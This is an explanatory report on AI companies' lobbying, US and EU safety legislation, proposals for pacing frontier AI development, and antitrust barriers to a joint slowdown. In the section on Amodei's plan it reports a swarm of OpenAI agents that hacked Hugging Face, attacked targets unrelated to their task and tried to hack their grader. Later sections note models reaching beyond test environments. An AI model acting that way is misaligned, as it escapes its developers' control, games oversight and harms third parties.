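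The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Almost a quarter, 267, were anonymous in the copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved. Two days later the total had reached 1,273, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026).

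The signature counts don't measure what share of AI workers agree with the letter. People choose whether to sign, often after hearing from colleagues, and nobody records why others didn't. Some may have disagreed, while others may have missed the letter or feared for their jobs. The companies also employ many people who don't work on frontier models, so it's unclear what total to compare the signatures with.

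The signatories did not all want the same thing. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms before the government stepped in.

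Signing the letter may have been fairly easy for some employees because their employers were sympathetic. Amodei himself signed, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement from OpenAI saying it hoped to contribute to government-led work on such tools. The letter is still good evidence that some senior people at rival companies wanted a way to slow down together, which fits models in which firms race but would prefer a common rule.

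Who signs an open letter depends heavily on what it demands. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. None of them signed that year's letter calling for a six-month pause, although *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the prominent researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it. Another letter, from the same summer as "Pacing the Frontier", defends open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It warns that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure (quoted in Willison, 2026).

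### Pressure on executives

In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. IBM sells AI and advice about it, so it benefits when executives feel this pressure. The question was about whether an investment would pay off, not whether safety controls were ready. Most respondents run companies that buy AI, so their answers are weak evidence about whether frontier developers release models too early.

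Only a handful of people run frontier developers, so a larger survey would not solve that problem. Those companies' documents and conduct are better evidence of the pressure their leaders face than an average across thousands of firms.

Companies that buy AI may also want different rules than the companies that build it. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that some American businesses use Chinese open-weight models to save money and avoid depending on frontier developers that might later compete with them. Olson expects many businesses might revolt if a slowdown led the government to restrict those models. They might accept safety tests for the most powerful systems but oppose a rule that left them with fewer and more expensive suppliers.

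## What firms asked of lawmakers and what governments required

Competition could lead AI firms to oppose safety bills for fear of being slowed down, or to support bills that also bind their rivals for fear of being the only careful firm. Since 2024, American lawmakers have proposed specific bills, and companies' responses to them have tested both predictions.

### Who fought which bill

| Measure | Main requirements | Companies' positions | Outcome |
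|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plans, a way to shut a model down, yearly outside audits, and reasonable care to prevent catastrophes | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave hedged support after amendments; Elon Musk backed it | The governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic backed it | Law since September 2025 |
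| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours | Anthropic backed it; OpenAI welcomed the final version | Law since December 2025, after the governor had it weakened |
| Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws (2025) | Nothing from developers | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for it; Anthropic opposed it | The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 |
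| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Assessment of models by licensed outside evaluators, with a federal override of state laws on frontier AI | Anthropic circulated a weaker draft of its own | Before Congress |

SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, calls it a narrow bill that much of the industry still fought as hard as it could. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but fifteen months later his company was lobbying against the bill.

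Anthropic wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei attributes his mixed feelings to the difficulty of writing detailed rules before anyone knew what form the dangers would take. He says that under a fixed list of requirements, such as Anthropic's own safety framework, the ones that matter little can take 95% of the effort. A company can revise its own policy more easily than a legislature can revise a law. He therefore favored disclosure first, and stricter rules once the risks were clearer.

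SB 53 followed that approach, dropping the audits, the shutdown requirement and the duty of care but keeping the duty to publish. Lobbying by the technology industry still weakened it further, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed which employees the whistleblower rules protect.

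New York's law changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition of amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

In both states, the provisions that could have stopped a release disappeared, while the duties to publish and report survived. Companies seem to resist a rule more strongly the more it could delay them, and they treated their own voluntary promises the same way.

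Competition is only one possible reason for companies to oppose regulation, since a company with no rivals would also dislike fines and delays. Many companies said they objected to a patchwork of state laws but would accept a national law. The proposed ten-year ban was a good test of that claim, because it would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without creating national safety rules. According to the Financial Times, lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pressed for it anyway.

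President Trump tried again to block state AI laws in December 2025, with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and both Republican and Democratic states kept legislating, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

### Money on both sides

Companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and about $3 million for the same years. Meta reported $24.4 million for 2024, although it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. The filings show growing interest in AI law, but they list the bills a company discussed without saying whether it supported them.

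Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes strict state AI rules, and its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Federal election filings show that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a committee that supports Trump.

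Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Competitive pressure can't explain why money from two close competitors went to opposite sides of the same dispute, since both companies were under it. However, Brockman's donations were personal, so they are weaker evidence about OpenAI than Anthropic's gift is about Anthropic.

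### Why OpenAI changed its mind

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had opposed a year earlier. The request came a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wanted the law to cover the monitoring of models during training and testing, and to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI一改此前立场，呼吁加州强化AI安全法案* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI said recent events had shown the need for better protection.

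On September 9, it asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists the main requests:

- common methods for testing models and for independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents
- monitoring for models that act against their developer's intentions
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
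- alignment tests that a model must pass before release

OpenAI also backed four California bills, two of which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed the day before. OpenAI calls this strategy "reverse federalism", in which several states adopt compatible rules that Congress later turns into a national standard. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, sees the same change in OpenAI's negotiations over a chatbot law named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT.

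This behavior fits well with the prediction that firms want rules to bind their rivals. OpenAI's closer monitoring since the hack uses computing power that could go to research, and a legal requirement would make its rivals divert computing power too. But OpenAI also had a strong reason to help write any new law, because the hack had made it the obvious target, and either motive would have led to the same request.

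OpenAI has been less specific about speed. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reports. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead this work. According to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI's risks*, the proposal came just after talks between the United States and China. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed pacing AI development through joint action by developers, backed by government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier. OpenAI promised details later.

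In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how capable AI may become relative to people. They also proposed that developers prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold. Parekh notes that they named no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. The education researcher Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but a limit that each company applies to itself would leave the collective-action problem unsolved.

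### Anthropic's proposals of June, October and November

Anthropic has proposed national rules three times in six months, and the versions differ most on who could stop a dangerous model.

| | June essay | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorizes and inspects | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license |
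| Who can block a model | The government, after an outside assessment | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| Grounds for blocking it | Unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Unacceptable risk to the public |
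| What the government could stop | Release | Release or use | Release, training and use inside the company |

In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on June 10. He compared the models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they may carry passengers. He wanted a strong regulator, but with protection against political favoritism. An executive order from President Trump had just set up a weaker arrangement, in which companies could volunteer to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release.

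Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts these events and calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

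Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to make its own case in court before it could block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. The danger justifying a block would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

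Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators and would never let the Commerce Department set any. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Similar competition made New York's emissions tests more lenient.

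The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model in use. He thinks the draft would probably have made dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law. Hashim does praise the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

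Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals" the company had advocated since June. This claim is hard to accept for the provisions in the table. Under the June proposals, the government would have authorized and inspected private evaluators, and it could have blocked a model without first persuading a court that disaster was imminent.

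The forced withdrawal in June plausibly explains the change. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worries more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. Anthropic had just lost its best products for almost three weeks, so it had an obvious reason to want a judge involved. This is self-protection against a government rather than a competitor.

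After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Amodei's November 30 essay then went well beyond the June proposal. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes one way to limit self-improvement, which is to make developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. To pace the whole industry, Amodei now prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. In September he had also considered capping the computing power that companies use for research. Parekh points out that a cap, unlike thresholds, would directly reduce demand for chips. He also thinks the testing and pacing rules together come close to a license to train.

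Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He would keep companies that comply liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points. He would accept federal law overriding state law on matters such as deepfakes or the labeling of AI content, but not on frontier safety.

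The November essay lists principles, while the October draft was a legal text that Anthropic was privately showing lawmakers. Where the two conflict, the draft is probably better evidence of what the company would settle for. Public criticism and the Democrats' winning both houses of Congress in November may since have changed what Anthropic thinks it can get, and a new bill would show which version it intends to pursue.

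That bill would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override his veto. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats.

### Whether the companies want rules for their own benefit

The simplest accusation of regulatory capture is that large companies want rules that small ones can't afford. A law that cost every developer $50 million a year would take about 0.07% of Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate, but 10% for a company with $500 million in revenue. The laws passed so far mostly avoid this problem. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The big companies also fought SB 1047, although it was aimed at models that few small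 firms could afford to train.

A better version of the accusation is that companies shape what the rules say. Frontier developers know more about their models than any legislator, so lawmakers depend on them for advice. The AI Now Institute argues that this happened after 2023, when American and British safety institutes worked with the industry on standards and most commitments stayed voluntary. It adds that concern about future catastrophes often displaced attention to harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. A company can sincerely and publicly support regulation while steering lawmakers toward tests it already passes, evaluators it pays, and a national law that overrides stricter state laws. Stanciuc makes a similar point about OpenAI, that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

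A limit on the speed of AI development could benefit today's leading firms more than any other rule, because it would keep them ahead and spare them the expense of racing one another. Export controls on chips also fit the accusation of self-interest well. Amodei supports three bills to tighten these controls, which mainly burden Chinese developers and American chip makers.

The companies can reply that the rules they now request would bind them first. Anthropic has asked for the government to have the power to stop its training runs and for evaluators inside its offices. Amodei also says that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. The race models support his argument, since they imply that a firm willing to slow down if its rivals did should ask for this kind of law. A self-interested proposal may still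 be a good one, just as a law requiring smoke alarms can save lives even though it profits the companies that sell them.

Since both explanations predict public support for rules, public support can't settle the dispute. Other evidence could:

| Question | If the company wants protection from rivals | If it wants a rule that lets everyone slow down |
|---|---|---|
| What does it propose in private? | Weaker enforcement than it requests in public | The same as in public |
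| What does it do when it falls behind? | It drops its support for limits on speed | It keeps supporting them |
| Who should choose and pay the evaluators? | The developers | The regulator |
| What does it say about stricter state laws? | A national law should cancel them | States may keep them |
| What happens after the law passes? | Evaluators rarely fail an established company | Some releases of established companies are late or never happen |

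On this evidence, Anthropic's October draft looks bad because it privately proposed weaker enforcement than the June essay had requested, allowed developers to pay their evaluators, and would have canceled state laws. But its leniency would have helped OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, so it doesn't fit the idea that Anthropic wanted to handicap its rivals. The November essay looks better on every question that can be answered from a document. OpenAI's support for strict state laws also counts in OpenAI's favor, although the company expects them to lead to a national standard that it will help shape.

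Anthropic and OpenAI have both been among the leaders throughout this period, so there is no answer yet to the most informative question, which is what a company does after it falls behind.

### The argument that rules would let China win

Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* recounts that Trump and his allies have long presented regulation as a way to lose a global race, and that he responded in similar terms to calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Democrats have also appealed to competition. In October 2024, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued that the government should help American developers so that the country would stay ahead of China, according to the AI Now Institute.

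Companies also cite competition with China, for different purposes. OpenAI relied heavily on it in March 2025 when it asked the White House to free developers from state AI laws. Amodei also believes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, but he wants safety rules at home, tighter controls on chips and on Chinese access to American data centers, and better protection against model theft. Jensen Huang has been on the other side of the debate over China all year, according to Parekh. Huang runs the chip maker Nvidia, which would earn more if it could sell China its best chips.

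The argument holds only if a rule would slow American developers substantially while Chinese ones keep their pace. The American lead must also be small enough to disappear as a result, and the United States must have no better way to protect it. Losing the lead must also be worse than the accidents the rule would prevent.

Whether regulation would erase the American lead over China depends on the rule. If Chinese models were six months behind and every American model waited 30 days for a safety review, the lead among released models would shrink to five months. It would then hold steady, because developers could train the next model during the review. A limit on the pace of research would reduce the lead much more. If American progress halved and China's continued at its old speed, the six-month lead would be gone in a year. The argument about losing the lead is therefore weak against testing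 and disclosure rules, but stronger against limits on the pace of research.

Even when applied to pacing, the calculation assumes that Chinese developers advance independently. But some of them train their models on the answers of stronger American ones, a method called distillation, so they would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly. Export controls also help preserve the large American advantage in computing power that Parrack describes. The argument has to rule them out because they are a less burdensome way to protect the lead.

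The last condition is a judgment about values and probabilities, so reasonable people can disagree about it. Someone who thinks advanced AI would give China permanent military superiority, and the risk of losing control of AI is tiny, should accept more haste than someone who believes the reverse. But an AI system that escaped its makers would be dangerous whichever country built it, so winning the race protects a country against its rival but not against that risk.

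### What governments did while they were racing

In June 2026, the US government took a leading American developer's two best models off the market, weeks after the company had started selling access to some of the most capable AI in the world. Whether or not its security reasons were good, the government did not act as though any delay would let China win. The administration has treated regulation by Congress and the states as a threat to American leadership while keeping broad power to intervene itself.

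The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most such uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

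The European Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready and many countries had not yet appointed their regulators. It also presented the amendment as part of a wider effort to make European business more competitive. A year earlier, more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause on the same grounds. The AI Now Institute cites other causes, including elections that moved European politics to the right and pressure from the Trump administration. It also notes that in early 2025 the Commission dropped a planned law on liability for harm done by AI.

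The delay is weak evidence about frontier developers, because most of the postponed duties fall on the makers and users of specific applications. The act's separate obligations for general-purpose models, including safety requirements for the most powerful ones, had already started to apply in August 2025. Stanciuc notes the irony that OpenAI asked Congress for something close to the European system just after the EU had agreed to scale it back.

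Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to its public to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if their service can influence public opinion. American law has never required this kind of permission for a chatbot. The Chinese rules are mainly meant to control political content, and they don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

The Chinese government may now extend its rules to the dangers that worry Western researchers. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* appeared the same month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show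 signs of escaping human constraints and that a rapid increase in AI's intelligence could threaten human survival.

Plans and essays are easy to write, and outsiders will find it hard to check whether Chinese companies slow down. But the claim that China would ignore safety while America regulated is now a prediction that the available evidence only partly supports. Chinese officials have also presented themselves as supporters of international cooperation, and they object to treating AI governance as a contest that others must stop China from winning.

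The two governments have agreed on one modest measure, steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced during the Chinese president's state visit in September. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could keep an accident from turning into a military crisis, for example if an escaped model attacked computers in the other country. But neither side would learn from it how fast the other is developing AI, which rivals need to know to slow down together.

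### Where competition changed a rule

The clearest effect of competition in this record is a set of restrictions, the American export controls on advanced chips. They exist because of rivalry between countries and are meant to keep China behind, so they restrict a competitor while leaving American developers free to compete.

In Europe, competition probably changed the timing of a rule. Some delay would have been necessary anyway, because the standards companies needed to follow had not been written. But the Commission chose to amend the law as part of a competitiveness program, and companies had cited competitiveness when they asked for a pause. It is impossible to say how much of the extra 12 to 16 months is due to each cause.

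The changes to SB 53 and the RAISE Act are good evidence that companies can weaken a bill, but less convincing evidence that competition made them do it. Showing that would require an example of a company accepting a provision on condition that its rivals faced it too, or opposing one because some rivals would escape it. The closest example is OpenAI's request that California require monitoring, and in that case competition may have made a law stricter.

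In the debate over SB 1047, competitiveness was mainly an argument that others made to Governor Newsom. The eight Democratic members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that they worried about California's "innovation economy". In his veto message, Newsom praised the state's leading position in AI, but he objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost, even if their use was harmless. He signed SB 53 a year later, when AI companies were competing at least as hard, so competition alone can't explain the veto.

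The federal override is the best example of a case where appeals to competition didn't decide the outcome. Its supporters warned that fifty sets of state rules would help China. Republican senators, most of whom share Trump's wish to beat China, still voted almost unanimously to remove the ban on enforcing state laws. Many of them put keeping their own states' laws on child safety and deepfakes ahead of competition with China.

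## The attempt at a joint slowdown in autumn 2026

The United States had no national safety law for frontier AI in September 2026, so any slowdown had to start with the companies. On Saturday, September 12, leading figures at four rival developers backed a slowdown. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m., and that Elon Musk agreed with it at 11 a.m., OpenAI's Sam Altman at 12:30 p.m., and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m.

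Anthropic had already raised the idea in June, when it wanted developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. In July, more than a thousand employees of competing companies asked for tools to slow development. In the days before the essay, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. Seven weeks before an election, members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House to keep them in session so that they could act.

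### Amodei's plan

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had been improving much faster, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by the swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

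He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models are far more informative. He believed developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained even a year or two before models reached critical capabilities and spent that time on alignment.

His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an outside team ongoing access much like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess how the company trains its models.
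- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The embedded evaluators were the only measure Anthropic adopted on its own. The race models would predict this, since a company can admit evaluators without falling behind its rivals. Evaluators could also make a later agreement easier to enforce. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace.

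*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports four possible agreements that Amodei described for the global step, from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. The second would be to test models before release, and the third would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The hardest would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or even pause it.

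Amodei's timetable is hard to reconcile with his view of China. He hopes to gain a year or two, but Berkowitz quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian countries. If the lead is six months, their developers can gain about six months. To gain more, they would need China to slow down as well, or export controls to widen the lead first.

### What his rivals agreed to

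Altman's endorsement was the most detailed. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

Altman seems to have meant something milder than Amodei. He said that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be" because of the significant cost of monitoring and of safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. A company could slow down in this sense just by doing more safety work, whereas Amodei also wanted limits on the pace itself.

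Musk wrote "Dario is right", a surprise because he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work. He chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, but does not run Google, so his post did not commit the company to anything. None of the three named a speed, a date or a limit on research.

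President Trump resisted the calls to slow down because he wanted to stay ahead of China. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they had made "just another bid for regulatory capture" or were playing election politics.

Smaller developers objected for their own reasons. Aidan Gomez runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, which competes with all four. He complained that a few powerful companies in one country would decide how fast AI should advance. He argued that if AI is as important as they say, its rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies" with a waiver from antitrust law.

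### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements as illegal regardless of the reasons for them, including agreements to fix prices or divide up a market. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

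Safety is a weak defense under either test. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would produce shoddy and dangerous work. The Court replied that the Sherman Act does not let companies decide that competition itself is bad for the public.

Felstead describes a scheme in which AI companies would tell each other when a model failed a safety threshold, and all would stop developing that kind of model until they had dealt with the danger. He thinks this could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but a court could readily see it as an agreement to restrict output, much like oil companies agreeing to pump less.

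Sharing safety information is less risky because each company still decides for itself what to build and when. Companies can exchange test methods, report incidents to each other or try to break each other's safeguards. Even so, companies have been cautious. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released, and Felstead suggests that the two companies may have feared attention from regulators.

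A company that decides on its own to slow down does not break this part of the law, because it has made no agreement. Rivals may even copy each other, since the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior cannot support a claim without facts that suggest an agreement. This part of the law therefore allows the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm watches the other and responds. The companies would lose much of that protection if they discussed their schedules.

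A developer can easily cross the line between acting alone and making an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful developer that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to start assisting it. Felstead thinks OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the other developer would presumably require that developer's consent, and the two would then have an agreement.

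### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

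The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed with each other, and public praise from several executives for the same essay is weak evidence of that. They may also struggle to show harm if the companies kept improving their products as fast as before. The companies' best defense could be that they didn't slow down, though this would be awkward for executives who had just called for a slowdown.

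But even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. Companies that lose an antitrust case normally pay three times the damage they caused. Lawyers for a company that is about to sell shares therefore have good reason to keep its executives away from any meeting about the pace of AI development.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request "a ruse". They and Altman are right that much of Amodei's plan doesn't need a waiver, since any company can admit evaluators, improve its monitoring or delay a model without asking its rivals. But companies can't agree on a speed limit without talking to each other, and that is the part of the plan that would end the race.

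Felstead proposed several remedies in March, before the dispute began:

| Remedy | Who would have to act | What it would protect |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the law on joint research, which now excludes agreements to restrict output | Congress | Temporary joint pauses in response to a specific danger |
| Copy the exemption in a 2015 cybersecurity law | Congress | Sharing information about AI risks |
| Restore and update the guidelines on cooperation between competitors, withdrawn in December 2024 | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Safety research of the kinds that the guidelines describe |
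| Ask for a review of a particular plan | The Justice Department, at the companies' request | That plan, from action by the department |

Only the first of these remedies is designed to allow a joint slowdown. It would allow a halt after a company finds a dangerous ability or flaw, but might not cover a standing limit on the speed of research.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement among AI firms to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. Several thought courts could already tell real safety cooperation from a cartel. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another thought Congress would write a rule that technology soon made obsolete. At least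 one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

Experts also disagreed about whether courts may weigh safety against lost competition. One cited the engineers' case to argue that they may not, and warned that companies would soon use other social goals as excuses for cartels. If this expert is right, the rule of reason would not protect a slowdown whose only benefit was safety.

Guidance would have done little about the subscribers' lawsuit, because it tells companies what the government intends to do, and private customers can still sue under the Sherman Act. A law that limited every developer's pace would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree on anything. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation because, the expert argued, the major developers had proved they lack the incentive to keep AI safe.

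### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the term Trump wants the government to use for AI. He called the accord "morally binding" and, in remarks quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague 'Morally Binding' AI Deal* (2026), "almost like a constitution in a way."

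The accord has four layers of controls, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length:

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | What the accord leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems | How dangerous a model must be before the company holds it back |
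| Internal checks | Give a team the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a release |
| Outside audit | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended | Which auditor to choose, and how much to publish |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems | How much risk is acceptable |

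The promise about hacking responds to recent incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond a test environment.

The outside auditor checks only whether a company's controls work as intended. It would catch a broken control, but it might not object that the company needed more controls. A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as designed.

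Gan expects the accord not to slow the race because it has no penalties and no limit on speed. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. Antitrust law generally allows rivals to set technical standards together, but talks about how fast each will develop its products carry much more legal risk. The companies' lawyers would therefore probably tell them not to discuss a slowdown at these meetings.

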